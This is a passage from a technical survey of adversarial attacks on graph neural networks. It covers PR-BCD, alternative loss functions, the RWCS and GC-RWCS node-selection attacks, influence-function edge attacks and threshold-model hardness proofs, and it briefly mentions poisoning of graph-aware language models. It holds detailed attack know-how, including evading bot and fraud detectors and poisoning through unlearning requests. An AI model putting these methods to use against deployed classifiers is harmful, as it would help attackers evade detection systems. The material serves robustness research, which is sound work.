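
The relaxed search still stores a number for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) report in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* that such an attack takes around 20 GB of memory on Pubmed. For Products, a graph with 2.4 million nodes, the adjacency matrix alone would take 24 TB.

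If the attacker has a single target, most of the graph is irrelevant. Li and colleagues' attack, SGA, extracts the part of the graph within two steps of the target, uses SGC as the surrogate model, and flips the edges with the largest derivatives. On Pubmed, SGA was up to 1,976 times faster than Nettack in direct attacks.

Geisler and colleagues wanted to attack all nodes at once, so they couldn't cut the graph down. They relied instead on the fact that the final attack flips only a small share of the pairs. Their method, projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), runs Xu and colleagues' search on a small random sample of pairs and keeps refreshing the sample:

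1. Draw a random block of pairs, and set all their flip probabilities to zero.
2. Compute derivatives for the pairs in the block only, update their probabilities and project them onto the budget.
3. Keep the pairs whose probabilities are above zero, and replace the others with new random pairs.
4. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing pairs and fine-tune the probabilities of those that remain.
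5. Flip each pair at random with its final probability, staying within the budget.

If more than half of the pairs in the block have a probability above zero, step 3 drops those with the lowest probabilities so that half of the block is always new. A greedy version, GR-BCD, flips the pairs with the largest derivatives in each block. In both methods, memory grows with the size of the block, not with the number of possible edges. On a large graph most pairs never appear in any block, but the attack only needs to find enough harmful edges, even if they aren't the best ones.

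On Cora-ML, where the full search fits in memory, sampling did not weaken the attack. With 10% of the edges changed, PR-BCD lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, and the full search lowered it to 66.2%. On Products, changing about 2% of the edges pushed accuracy below 60%, the accuracy of a model that ignores the edges. Geisler and colleagues conclude that GNNs on large graphs are not robust. That conclusion is fair for this kind of budget, but 2% of the edges in Products is more than a million edges, and the attacker may place them anywhere.

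PR-BCD is a white-box attack that assumes perfect knowledge of the graph, the model and the labels. Geisler and colleagues defend this as the right assumption for measuring the worst case. They also say that the attack is not guaranteed to be close to optimal, so a model that withstands it could still be vulnerable to a better attack.

PR-BCD has mostly replaced the earlier methods for testing robustness. In Geisler and colleagues' tests, a single-target version was slightly stronger than Nettack on Cora-ML and also beat SGA on arXiv, a graph of about 169,000 papers. With a budget of a quarter of the target's degree, it made a GCN misclassify 92% of targets, compared with 58% for SGA. Part of that gap arose because PR-BCD attacked the GCN directly, while SGA used a surrogate model. When the victim was an SGC, the same kind of model as SGA's surrogate, the gap narrowed to 91% versus 83%.

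### When the loss rises and accuracy doesn't fall

While attacking large graphs, Geisler and colleagues noticed that the cross-entropy often went up without any drop in accuracy. The attack was spending its budget on nodes that the model already got wrong, as in the earlier two-class example. (Ma and colleagues had seen a gap between loss and errors in their 2020 feature attack, but Geisler and colleagues argue that its cause is different.)

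The slope of the loss explains why. Let $m$ be a node's margin over the highest-scoring other class. With two classes, the cross-entropy is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, which rises at a rate of $1/(1+e^m)$ as $m$ falls. This rate is highest for nodes with very negative margins.

Geisler and colleagues compared several replacements, including these three:

- The Carlini-Wagner loss, in the form they use, is $\min(-m, 0)$. It goes flat once the prediction is wrong, so the attacker stops pushing, but it treats all correct nodes alike and may waste effort on those with large margins. Ma and colleagues' 2020 version, which is flat while the prediction is right, is a different function.
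- The masked cross-entropy is the ordinary cross-entropy averaged over only those nodes that are still correct.
- The tanh margin is $-\tanh(m)$. It is steep near the decision boundary and almost flat on both sides.

The first three columns of numbers below give the slope for a node that is wrong by 3, barely right, and right by 3, assuming two classes. The last two give a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML after Geisler and colleagues changed 5% of the edges. Its accuracy before the changes was 82.7%.

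| Loss | $m=-3$ | $m=0.2$ | $m=3$ | Greedy attack | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 77.1% | 76.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0 | 1 | 1 | 75.7% | 78.4% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 71.3% | 76.0% |
| Tanh margin | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 71.7% | 72.6% |

Cross-entropy gives a badly misclassified node twice the weight of one that the attacker could flip with a small perturbation. Excluding the already misclassified nodes from the greedy attack's loss increased the drop in accuracy from 5.6 points to 11.4.

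The masked loss barely helped PGD, which Geisler and colleagues attribute to the projection. Once a node is misclassified, its loss is flat, so the gradient no longer increases the weights of its edges. The projection keeps subtracting $\mu$ from these weights in every round until the edges lose their weight and the model classifies the node correctly again. The tanh margin avoids this because it still has a small gradient after the prediction changes, which moves the node a safe distance past the decision boundary.

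The tanh margin isn't always the best choice. Geisler and colleagues took the edges they had found with PGD and tested them on a model defended with Soft Median, which gives less weight to neighbors far from the median. With 10% of the edges changed, the model's accuracy was 74.5% with the cross-entropy edges and 75.8% with the tanh-margin edges. Its advantage over cross-entropy is also clearest at small budgets, because a large budget lets the attacker target confident nodes as well.

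In 2022 Liu and colleagues tackled the same bias by reweighting the gradient, which they called gradient debiasing.

### Gradient attacks in 2025 and 2026

Strong tests of a model's robustness to edge changes now usually use PGD or PR-BCD with the tanh margin loss. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) uses both attacks with this loss, along with LR-BCD, a variant that also limits the changes around each node. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023) runs PR-BCD on the arXiv graph because the full search doesn't fit in memory. A GCN's accuracy there fell from 71.9% to 63.1% with 1% of the edges changed, and to 41.8% with 10%. The paper's proposed model kept 61.2% accuracy with 10% changed, so an attack's results on an undefended GCN are weak evidence of how well it works against a good defense.

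Nettack and Metattack are no longer the strongest attacks when the attacker has the model, but researchers still use them, particularly when the attacker doesn't. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) evaluates Nettack and other attacks, and *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) uses meta-gradients to attack models that predict missing edges.

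Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)*, tested both attacks on language models that take a graph as part of their input. One of them, LLaGA, turns a node's neighborhood into a sequence that a language model can read. When Metattack changed 10% of the edges in Cora, LLaGA's accuracy fell from 89% to 79% if the changes came before training, and to 44% if they came afterwards. Zügner and Günnemann saw the reverse with a GCN, where Metattack's edges lowered accuracy through their effect on training. Olatunji and colleagues attribute the weak effect of poisoning to the language model's robust representations and the extra context it supplies.

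In *The Confidence Trap*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use gradients to attack a model's confidence without changing its predicted labels. In their example, a fraud detector still flags an account, but its confidence drops from 99% to 60%, so a person has to review the case. The attack is white-box and starts from the same first-order estimate as the early greedy attacks, the derivative of the loss with respect to an edge. Its loss measures how far the predicted probabilities are from uniform.

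The difficulty is that a single edge can easily change the label as well. Dang and colleagues therefore use derivatives a second time, to predict whether a flip would let the second most likely class overtake the first. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two highest probabilities, the label should survive as long as

$$p_1 - p_2 + \frac{\partial (p_1 - p_2)}{\partial A_{uv}}\,\Delta A_{uv} > 0.$$

They rerank the candidate edges with this test and keep several partial solutions at once so that one bad early choice doesn't end the search. In their experiments, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew substantially, with little loss of accuracy.

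*Attack by Unlearning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2026) describes an attack that exploits the right to have one's data deleted. Many services can't practically retrain a model whenever a user leaves, so they apply "unlearning", a quick update that approximately removes that user's influence. The attacker adds a few accounts to the training graph and later asks the service to delete them. The model works normally until the deletion, which damages its predictions for everyone else.

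Choosing what those accounts should look like is a two-level problem like Metattack's, except that the inner level includes unlearning as well as training. The attacker can't see how the service unlearns, so Zhang and colleagues approximate the unlearning with gradient updates on a surrogate model, which also predicts the labels the attacker is missing. They describe the setting as black-box because the attacker sees neither the model nor its outputs. However, the attacker does have the original training graph and knows that the victim is a GNN that uses unlearning.

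## 2020: random walks in place of gradients

A gradient-based attack needs a model to differentiate, either the victim or a surrogate. In 2020 Ma and colleagues found that an attacker can choose which nodes to alter without such a model. They derived the average gradient of a GCN, and the part that differs from node to node depends only on the graph.

### The average derivative of a GCN

They started from a theorem that Xu and colleagues proved in 2018, in the paper that introduced JK-Net. The theorem concerns the derivative $\partial H_j/\partial x_i$, which measures how strongly the features of node $i$ affect the output of node $j$. By the chain rule, this derivative is a sum with one term for each $L$-step path from $j$ to $i$, including paths that stay at a node for a step. For each layer, a path's term contains an averaging weight $1/d$, the learned matrix $W_l$, and ReLU factors that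 either pass on a change in $x_i$ or block it.

Whether a ReLU blocks a change depends on the features, so the exact derivative is hard to predict. Xu and colleagues assumed instead that the paths through the network switch on at random, all with the same probability $\rho$. Averaging over these switches gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial H_j}{\partial x_i}\right] = \rho\,[M^L]_{ji}\;W_L\cdots W_1.$$

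$M$ describes a random walk in which a walker at node $j$ moves to a random member of $\mathcal{N}_j$, so $M_{ji}$ is $1/d_j$ if $i$ is in $\mathcal{N}_j$ and 0 otherwise. $[M^L]_{ji}$ is the probability that a walker who starts at $j$ is at $i$ after $L$ steps. On the path A–B–C, a walker who starts at C reaches A in two steps with probability $1/2 \times 1/3 = 1/6$. The same share of a change to A's feature reached C in the earlier example.

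Since $\rho$ and the learned matrices are the same for every pair of nodes, the graph alone determines how the average derivatives compare. The assumption about ReLUs is not literally true of a trained network, and a NeurIPS reviewer of Ma and colleagues' paper worried that it might limit the attack's real-world use. Xu and colleagues checked the theorem on GCNs with two, four and six layers trained on Cora. For several nodes, they mapped the measured influence of the surrounding nodes next to the random-walk probabilities, and the two maps look much alike. The maps can differ at nodes with very high degree. The trained GCNs used Kipf and Welling's weights, which multiply each entry $[M^L]_{ji}$ by $\sqrt{d_j/d_i}$ and so reduce the influence of well-connected nodes.

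### The RWCS score

Ma and colleagues wanted to know how much the loss rises when the attacker adds $\epsilon$ to the features of one node $i$. To first order, the change is

$$\Delta_i \approx \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j^{\top}\,\frac{\partial H_j}{\partial x_i}\,\epsilon,$$

where $a_j$ is the derivative of node $j$'s loss with respect to its logits. They used the Carlini-Wagner loss, the highest logit minus the correct class's logit. If the model gets node $j$ wrong, $a_j$ therefore has a 1 for the predicted class, a −1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. If the model gets it right, $a_j$ is all zeros.

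The attacker can't see which nodes the model gets wrong, so Ma and colleagues added an assumption about labels. Every node has the same probability $q_k$ of belonging to class $k$, and a node of class $l$ has the same probability $p(k \mid l)$ of receiving the prediction $k$, wherever it is in the graph. The average of $a_j$ is then the same vector $c$ for every node. Combining this with the theorem gives

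$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_i] \approx C\sum_{j=1}^{N}[M^L]_{ji}, \qquad C = \rho\,c^{\top} W_L\cdots W_1\,\epsilon.$$

The attacker doesn't know $C$, but it is the same for every node. As long as $\epsilon$ pushes the loss up, the best node to alter is the one with the largest sum. Ma and colleagues call this sum of column $i$ of $M^L$ the random walk column sum (RWCS). On the path A–B–C with two layers, B scores 1.28, and A and C score 0.86 each. First-order effects add, so the attacker takes the $r$ highest-scoring nodes that satisfy the degree limit.

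This is nearly the calculation that Richardson and Domingos used to score customers in 2002, but it stops after exactly $L$ rounds.

PageRank, which Google used in its early search rankings, also ranks nodes by where random walks end up. Its walker never stops but sometimes restarts from a random node, whereas the RWCS walker takes exactly $L$ steps without restarting. As $L$ grows, the RWCS walker's final position depends less on where it started, and on a connected graph a node's score becomes proportional to its degree. RWCS and PageRank worked about equally well as attacks. With a GCN on Cora, accuracy fell to 79.5% under RWCS and 79.4% under PageRank.

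The derivation has two weaknesses. Because $a_j$ is zero for every correct prediction, the estimate counts only the extra loss on nodes that the model already gets wrong. Also, each entry of $c$ equals the share of nodes that the model assigns to a class minus the share that belong to it. If the model gets the class proportions exactly right, $c = 0$ and the formula gives no reason to prefer one node over another. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the score is useful.

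### More loss but few new mistakes

Ma and colleagues attacked a GCN on Citeseer with increasing perturbation strength $\lambda$, the amount they added to or subtracted from each affected feature. When they chose nodes by RWCS, the cross-entropy loss rose almost linearly with $\lambda$, which suggests that the first-order estimate was good over a wide range. The loss also rose much more than when they chose nodes by degree or by betweenness, which measures how many shortest paths between other nodes pass through a node.

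Accuracy fell at first but soon leveled off, while the loss kept climbing. Increasing the number of perturbed features instead of $\lambda$ had the same effect.

In other tests, RWCS was sometimes worse than picking nodes at random. Under the stricter degree limit, attacking random nodes reduced accuracy more in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. For example, a JK-Net's accuracy on Cora was 79.3% after an attack on nodes chosen by RWCS and 70.7% after an attack on random nodes.

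In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, a shorter workshop paper on the same attack, Ma, Ding and Mei (2020) traced the gap to nodes that the model already misclassifies, whose loss can rise without adding to the number of mistakes. RWCS scores each node as if it were the only one altered, so it can use its whole budget on nodes that influence the same targets. Kempe and colleagues had found the same redundancy among the best-connected physicists in their coauthorship network.

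### When does the misclassification rate have diminishing returns?

Ma and colleagues made the explanation more precise by asking, for each node $j$, which sets of altered nodes would make the model misclassify $j$. They call the collection of these sets the vulnerable set of $j$. They assume that altering more nodes never corrects a misclassification, so only the minimal sets matter, which are those with no smaller subset that also causes the misclassification.

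The size of these minimal sets depends on the strength of the perturbation. In the earlier example, account C has a margin of 0.2, and the model misclassifies it once the margin falls by more than that.

| Altered accounts | Fall in C's margin | With $\epsilon = 0.4$ | With $\epsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $\epsilon/6$ | 0.07, still right | 0.17, still right |
| B | $5\epsilon/12$ | 0.17, still right | 0.42, wrong |
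| A and B | $7\epsilon/12$ | 0.23, wrong | 0.58, wrong |

With the weaker perturbation, altering A or B alone does not cause a mistake, but altering both does, so returns increase. With the stronger one, altering B alone causes a mistake, and altering A as well gains nothing.

If the perturbation is so strong that every minimal set contains a single node, each altered node causes mistakes at a fixed group of nodes. The total number of mistakes is the size of the union of these groups, plus any mistakes the model made before the attack. This is a coverage problem, so the misclassification rate is submodular.

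Real perturbations won't be quite that strong everywhere, so Ma and colleagues proved an approximate version. Let $h(S)$ be the misclassification rate after the attacker alters the set $S$. Suppose that, whenever $S$ has more than one member, more than $r/(r+1)$ of the nodes that the model gets wrong are ones it would also get wrong if the attacker altered just one member of $S$. There is then a submodular function $\tilde h$ and a $\gamma$ below $1/r$ such that, for every $S$,

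$$(1-\gamma)\,\tilde h(S) \le h(S) \le (1+\gamma)\,\tilde h(S).$$

Greedy selection keeps a constant-factor guarantee for functions this close to submodular. However, the condition is demanding, since the share must be above 96% with about 25 altered nodes, as on Cora, and above 99% with the 197 altered nodes on Pubmed. The guarantee also requires the attacker to evaluate $h$, which is impossible without the model's predictions. The result is a reason to try a greedy method, but it doesn't guarantee that the one Ma and colleagues then proposed will work well.

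### GC-RWCS: covering targets one node at a time

GC-RWCS, short for greedily corrected RWCS, replaces the unknown misclassification rate with a rough guess about who affects whom:

1. Compute $M^L$. In each row, change the $l$ largest entries to 1 and all others to 0, so that each target has a list of the $l$ nodes that influence it most.
2. Among the nodes the attacker may alter, pick the one that appears on the most lists.
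3. Set to zero the row of every target whose list includes that node. The method treats these targets as already misclassified.
4. Remove the chosen node and all nodes within $k$ steps of it from the candidates.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are $r$ nodes.

In all the main experiments, Ma and colleagues used $L = 4$, $l = 30$ and $k = 1$, so step 4 removed only direct neighbors.

Suppose P is on the lists of eight accounts, Q is on seven of the same eight lists, and R is on four others. A plain ranking picks P and Q, which together cover eight accounts. GC-RWCS picks P, deletes the eight lists that contain it, and then picks R, which brings the total to twelve. Borgs and colleagues' reverse influence sampling uses the same procedure, but its sets come from simulated searches.

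The first step is crude because it assumes that altering any one of a target's 30 strongest influences is enough and that altering any other node does nothing. Step 4 relies on homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to be alike. Neighbors probably affect similar targets, so after choosing a node, the attacker looks for the next one outside its neighborhood. The workshop paper calls both corrections heuristics.

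### The 2020 experiments

Ma and colleagues tested the two-layer GCN and two versions of the seven-layer JK-Net: JKNetConcat, which joins the outputs of all the layers, and JKNetMaxpool, which takes their largest values. They repeated every test on 40 random splits of the nodes, with 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The attacker altered 1% of the nodes, under the 10% or 30% degree limit.

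Every node-selection method used the same perturbation vector, so differences between methods come only from the choice of nodes. The table gives test accuracy with the 10% limit and $\lambda = 1$. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Nodes chosen by | Cora, GCN | Cora, JKNetConcat | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, JKNetConcat | Pubmed, GCN | Pubmed, JKNetConcat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.6% | 86.2% | 75.1% | 72.9% | 85.7% | 85.8% |
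| Random | 81.3% | 68.8% | 71.3% | 60.8% | 82.0% | 75.9% |
| Degree | 78.2% | 60.7% | 67.5% | 52.5% | 78.9% | 63.4% |
| Betweenness | 79.7% | 60.5% | 68.9% | 53.5% | 78.5% | 67.1% |
| PageRank | 79.4% | 71.6% | 70.1% | 61.5% | 80.3% | 71.3% |
| RWCS | 79.5% | 71.2% | 69.9% | 60.8% | 79.8% | 70.7% |
| GC-RWCS | 78.5% | 52.7% | 65.1% | 46.6% | 77.3% | 62.1% |

GC-RWCS did the most damage in 16 of the 18 combinations of model, dataset and degree limit. Its largest effect was on JKNetConcat on Cora, where accuracy fell from 86.2% to 52.7%. Perturbing randomly chosen nodes lowered this model's accuracy by 17 points, so about half of the damage came from the perturbation itself and the rest from choosing the nodes well. In the Citeseer experiment with increasing $\lambda$, GC-RWCS raised the loss less than any other method but lowered accuracy the most once the perturbation was strong. This is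 good evidence that overlap was the problem with RWCS.

The results on the GCN are much weaker. On Cora, attacking the highest-degree nodes within the limit reduced accuracy to 78.2%, slightly lower than the 78.5% for GC-RWCS, and with the 30% limit the two tied at 80.7%. One reviewer complained that the improvement over simple baselines was often minor, and asked why the GCN was less affected. Depth is a likely reason, since a change can spread further in the JK-Nets. It may not fully explain the difference, though, since the accuracy of a graph attention network on Cora fell from 87.8% to 58.1%.

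The attacker apparently doesn't need to know how many layers the victim has. When Ma and colleagues varied $L$ from 3 to 7, the victim's accuracy under GC-RWCS usually changed by less than two percentage points. For JKNetConcat on Cora, it stayed between 52.1% and 54.3%.

Another reviewer made the more serious objection that the method was "not truly black-box", because Ma and colleagues built the perturbation vector from the victim model's averaged gradients. Ma and colleagues replied in the paper that such coarse information is usually available from domain knowledge. In the experiments, the choice of nodes is black-box, but a strict black-box attacker could not have computed the perturbation.

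They also ran one test that avoids the objection, using two generated graphs of 3,000 nodes, each with ten features and labels that followed from a known formula. The attacker knew a couple of the features with large weights in that formula but nothing about the trained GCN. On the first graph, with the 10% limit, GC-RWCS lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 74.0%, compared with 76.3% for betweenness and 79.3% for random nodes. On the second, it lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 77.5%, and degree again did slightly better, at 77.4%. So the attack works without the victim's gradients, but its advantage over simple rules was small in this test.

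The NeurIPS meta-reviewer called the experiments the main weakness of Ma and colleagues' paper and doubted that an attacker could alter 1% of the nodes. On a graph the size of TwiBot-22, 1% would be 10,000 accounts.

### A different kind of influence

In *Efficient Evasion Attacks to Graph Neural Networks via Influence Function*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) also used Xu and colleagues' assumption about ReLUs to remove the model's parameters from an attack. But they attacked one target at a time by adding or deleting its edges.

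Wang and colleagues define the influence of node $u$ on a target $v$ as the contribution that $u$'s features make to $v$'s score for $u$'s own class. On average, this influence is the total weight of all paths from $v$ to $u$ with as many steps as the model has layers, multiplied by a factor that depends on $u$'s features and class. Treating this factor as equal for all nodes is another approximation. The same path weights describe label propagation, an older method that spreads known labels along the edges by repeated averaging and has no learned parameters. Wang and colleagues can therefore attack label propagation and expect the attack to work on the GNN too.

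If $v$ belongs to class $y_v$ and the attacker wants the model to predict class $c$, the attack chooses edge changes that maximize

$$\sum_{u:\,y_u = c} I(v,u) \;-\; \sum_{u:\,y_u = y_v} I(v,u),$$

where $I(v,u)$ is the path weight from $v$ to $u$ in the altered graph. The attack is greedy. At each step it either links the target to a node of class $c$ or cuts a link to a node of class $y_v$, whichever raises the objective most. A bot operator would connect the account to genuine users and disconnect it from other bots.

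RWCS sums one node's influence on all nodes and needs no labels. Wang and colleagues instead sum the influence of all nodes on a single node, using labels to tell helpful influence from harmful. Their attacker also changes edges, which alters the random walk, so the path weights must be updated after each change, whereas RWCS computes $M^L$ only once. If the attacker doesn't know the labels, Wang and colleagues estimate them by querying the model, which the strict black-box setting forbids. Using these estimates lowers the attack's success rate by less than two percentage points.

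A 2024 version of the paper compared the attack with Nettack on 100 targets per dataset. Against a two-layer GCN, the two did about equally well with more than four edge changes, and Wang and colleagues' attack was 5 to 50 times faster. With fewer changes, Nettack was slightly better. With six changes on Cora, Wang and colleagues' attack gave 98% of the targets the intended wrong label. It also works directly on deeper models. On four-layer GCNs, its success rate was usually more than 10 percentage points higher than that of Nettack, which had to choose its edges using a two-layer surrogate.

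## 2021 to 2022: the attack rewritten as a threshold model

GC-RWCS uses rules of thumb to reduce overlap, and the 2020 theory behind it mostly covers perturbations so strong that a single altered node can cause a mistake. The 2021 paper, which appeared at the data-mining conference WSDM in 2022, starts again from the misclassification rate. Ma and colleagues average over the ReLUs, as they did in 2020, and show that the number of mistakes then equals the number of nodes that the attacker's chosen set activates in a linear threshold model.

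### From logits to thresholds

If a GCN has no constant terms, each logit is a sum over paths through the network. A path starts at one feature of one node and contributes that feature multiplied by the weights along the way, or nothing if a ReLU blocks it. Suppose again that every path is open with the same probability $\rho$. The average logits of node $j$ are then

$$\bar H_j = \rho \sum_{i=1}^{N} B_{ji}\, W x_i, \qquad W = W_L \cdots W_1,$$

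where $B = M^L$ is the matrix of random-walk probabilities from the 2020 attack. The average logits are linear in the features. For an SGC this holds without any averaging, because it has no ReLUs.

Now the attacker adds $\epsilon$ to the features of every node in $S$. The logits become

$$\bar H_j' = \bar H_j + s_j(S)\,u, \qquad s_j(S) = \sum_{i \in S} B_{ji}, \qquad u = \rho W \epsilon.$$

The vector $u$ has one entry per class and is the same for every node. The number $s_j(S)$ is the total weight with which the selected nodes reach node $j$, and the choice of $S$ affects node $j$ only through this number.

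Let $m_{jk}$ be node $j$'s margin over a rival class $k$ before the attack, and let $g_{jk} = u_k - u_{y_j}$ be the amount by which each unit of weight cuts that margin. After the attack the margin is $m_{jk} - g_{jk}\,s_j(S)$. If $g_{jk}$ is positive, the rival overtakes the correct class when

$$s_j(S) > \frac{m_{jk}}{g_{jk}}.$$

This ratio is the threshold $\theta_j$, the margin divided by the perturbation's effect on it. The attacker therefore wants to maximize

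$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\Big[\sum_{i \in S} B_{ji} > \theta_j\Big]$$

over all sets $S$ of at most $r$ nodes that satisfy the degree limit.

In the earlier example, account C's margin of 0.2 fell by $\epsilon$ for each unit of weight, so C's threshold is 0.5 with $\epsilon = 0.4$ and 0.2 with $\epsilon = 1$. B reaches C with weight 0.42, so altering B alone was enough only with $\epsilon = 1$. A stronger perturbation lowers the thresholds but does not change the weights.

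The formula also keeps the weights, which the attacker can get from the graph, separate from the unknown thresholds, which depend on the model, the features and the labels.

One weak step in the derivation is treating average logits as the model's actual logits. If a node's margin is 1 for three quarters of the ReLU patterns and −2 for the rest, its average margin is 0.25, so the formula counts the node as correct even though the model misclassifies it under a quarter of the patterns. The formula also assumes that $\rho$ stays the same when the features change. In the 2021 experiments, Ma and colleagues added 10 to, or subtracted 10 from, about 29 of Cora's 1,433 features, which otherwise lie between 0 and 1. A change that large probably switches many ReLUs near the altered nodes.

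The threshold also relies on every selected node getting the same $\epsilon$. If each node got a different perturbation, a seed's effect on a target would depend on the target's class as well as on the graph, and one table of weights would not be enough. In 2024, Yang and colleagues stopped using the same vector for every node and instead used a surrogate SGC to check, for each node, whether some permitted perturbation changes a neighbor's prediction.

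### Seeds on one side, targets on the other

The spreading doesn't take place on the original graph. Every node appears twice, on the left as a possible seed and on the right as a target, and an edge with weight $B_{ji}$ runs from seed $i$ to target $j$. For the path A–B–C and a two-layer model, the weights are:

| Target | From seed A | From seed B | From seed C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/6 |
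| B | 5/18 | 4/9 | 5/18 |
| C | 1/6 | 5/12 | 5/12 |

Each row adds up to 1 because its entries are the probabilities that a random walk ends at each node. The weights therefore satisfy Kempe and colleagues' condition that the weights for each node add up to at most 1.

The seeds act on the targets once, and then the process stops. Someone who adopts a product can go on to persuade friends, but a misclassified account doesn't make the model misclassify its neighbors, because a GNN passes features along the edges, not predicted labels. The spread from neighbor to neighbor happens inside the model's $L$ layers, and $B$ already includes it.

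The attack also differs from the marketing problem in smaller ways. Kempe and colleagues count the seeds as active, whereas here an altered node counts only if the model misclassifies it. Thresholds can also fall outside the range 0 to 1, and a node with a threshold above 1 stays correctly classified even if the attacker alters the whole graph.

### A threshold that depends on the attack

With more than two classes, the definition of $\theta_j$ has to specify which wrong class it uses. Ma and colleagues use the one with the highest logit after the perturbation. But that class can change with $S$, which changes the threshold, whereas the thresholds in an influence maximization problem are fixed before anyone chooses the seeds.

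Suppose a node's margin over class P is 0.2 and falls by 0.5 per unit of weight, while its margin over class Q is 0.6 and falls by 2 per unit.

| Total weight | Margin over P | Margin over Q | Top rival | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | P | 0.4 |
| 0.35 | 0.03 | −0.10 | Q | 0.3 |

Each row gives the right verdict, but the node has no single threshold.

For nodes that the model classifies correctly before the attack, there is a simple repair, which isn't in the paper. All the margins of such a node start out positive. If $g_{jk} \le 0$, the margin over class $k$ never shrinks, so that class never overtakes. Every other class overtakes exactly when $s_j(S)$ exceeds $m_{jk}/g_{jk}$. The model makes a mistake as soon as one class has overtaken, so the threshold is

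$$\theta_j = \min_{k:\,g_{jk} > 0} \frac{m_{jk}}{g_{jk}},$$

or infinity if no class has a positive $g_{jk}$. This doesn't depend on $S$. In the example it is 0.3.

The same repair doesn't work for every node that the model already gets wrong, because the perturbation can correct some of them. Suppose the correct class's margin over the predicted class is −0.1 and rises by 1 per unit of weight. The model is wrong while the total weight is below 0.1 and right above it. If the correct class's margin over a third class starts at 0.3 and falls by 1 per unit, the model becomes wrong again above 0.3. No threshold can describe this behavior, because an active node in a threshold model never becomes inactive. In 2020, Ma and colleagues explicitly assumed that altering more nodes never corrects a mistake. A GCN misclassifies about 15% of test nodes on Cora and 25% on Citeseer before any attack, though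 the perturbation will correct only some of them.

The same algebra also implies a limit on the attack. Since $u$ is the same for every node, the perturbation pushes all the predictions in the same direction. If class $k$ has the largest entry in $u$, no other class's score rises relative to that of $k$, so the attack cannot turn a correct prediction for class $k$ into a mistake. On TwiBot-22, a perturbation that makes accounts look more human could create mistakes only among the 14% of accounts that are bots, and it might correct the predictions for some humans whom the model had wrongly flagged. A perturbation in the opposite direction could create mistakes among the other 86%. The limit matters less with seven classes, as on Cora.

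### Choosing the best set is still hard

Suppose the attacker somehow knew every threshold. Finding the best set would still be NP-hard, at least for two-sided graphs in general. Ma and colleagues prove this with the set cover network that Kempe and colleagues had used for the cascade model. They set the thresholds so low that any one set containing an element activates it. (The printed condition is more than $n + r$ active nodes, seeds included, which is impossible with $n$ elements and $r$ seeds. It should be at least $n + r$.)

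The weights in this proof can be anything, while an attacker's weights must be the random-walk probabilities of a real graph. A special case of a hard problem is sometimes easy, so the proof leaves open whether the attack itself is hard. A different reduction, again not from the paper, settles the question:

1. Take any graph, and give all its nodes the same features and the same correct class. Every row of $B$ adds up to 1, so every node has the same average logits and the same threshold.
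2. Make the perturbation strong enough to push this threshold below the smallest nonzero entry of $B$. The model now misclassifies a node as soon as $S$ contains any node within $L$ steps of it.
3. For a one-layer model, ask whether $r$ altered nodes can make every prediction wrong. They can if some $r$ nodes are together adjacent to all the others.

The question in step 3 is the dominating set problem, which is NP-hard. A fast method for finding the best attack would solve it.

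Knowing the thresholds can also make greedy selection useless. On the path A–B–C, now with a one-layer model, accounts A and C each reach account B with weight 1/3. If B's threshold is 0.5, altering C alone does not change B's prediction, but altering C after A raises the total to 2/3 and causes a mistake. C therefore adds 0 mistakes to the empty set and 1 to {A}, which is the opposite of diminishing returns. If every target were like this, each such seed would have a gain of zero in the first round, and a greedy attacker would have no basis for choosing among them.

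Kempe and colleagues proved that influence maximization is hard to approximate even roughly when the thresholds are known, but their proof doesn't apply here because it needs a second step of spread, which a two-sided graph doesn't have. Another hard problem, finding the $r$ people in a network with the most friendships among themselves, can be written on a two-sided graph. Each person becomes a possible seed, and each friendship becomes a target with a threshold of 0.5 and a weight of 1/3 from each of the two friends. A friendship then becomes active only if both friends are seeds, so the best $r$ seeds are the $r$ people with the most friendships among themselves.

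This is the densest $k$-subgraph problem. *Almost-Polynomial Ratio Almost-ETH-Hardness of Approximating Densest k-Subgraph* (Manurangsi, 2016) proved that no polynomial-time algorithm comes within a factor of $2^{(\log n)^{1-\varepsilon}}$ of the optimum, for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$, assuming that 3SAT, a standard logic problem, takes almost exponential time to solve. The factor grows faster than any power of $\log n$, so under that assumption no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant fraction of the optimum, such as 63%. These weights are arbitrary too, and the real attack might be easier to approximate.

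### Diminishing returns on average

The attacker doesn't know the thresholds, and as in the marketing problem this turns out to help. Ma and colleagues treat each $\theta_j$ as a random number and maximize the expected number of mistakes. Let $F_j(x)$ be the probability that $\theta_j$ is at most $x$. Ignoring exact ties, the model gets node $j$ wrong with probability $F_j(s_j(S))$, so the expected number of mistakes is

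$$h(S) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} F_j\Big(\sum_{i \in S} B_{ji}\Big).$$

They prove that $h$ is submodular if every $F_j$ is concave on the nonnegative numbers.

The proof looks at one target at a time. Let $S$ be a subset of $T$, and let $v$ be a node outside $T$. Since the weights are never negative, the total weight $s$ from $S$ is at most the total weight $t$ from $T$. Adding $v$ raises both totals by the same amount, $b = B_{jv}$. A concave function rises at least as much over a step of length $b$ that starts at $s$ as over an equal step that starts further along, at $t$:

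$$F_j(s + b) - F_j(s) \;\ge\; F_j(t + b) - F_j(t).$$

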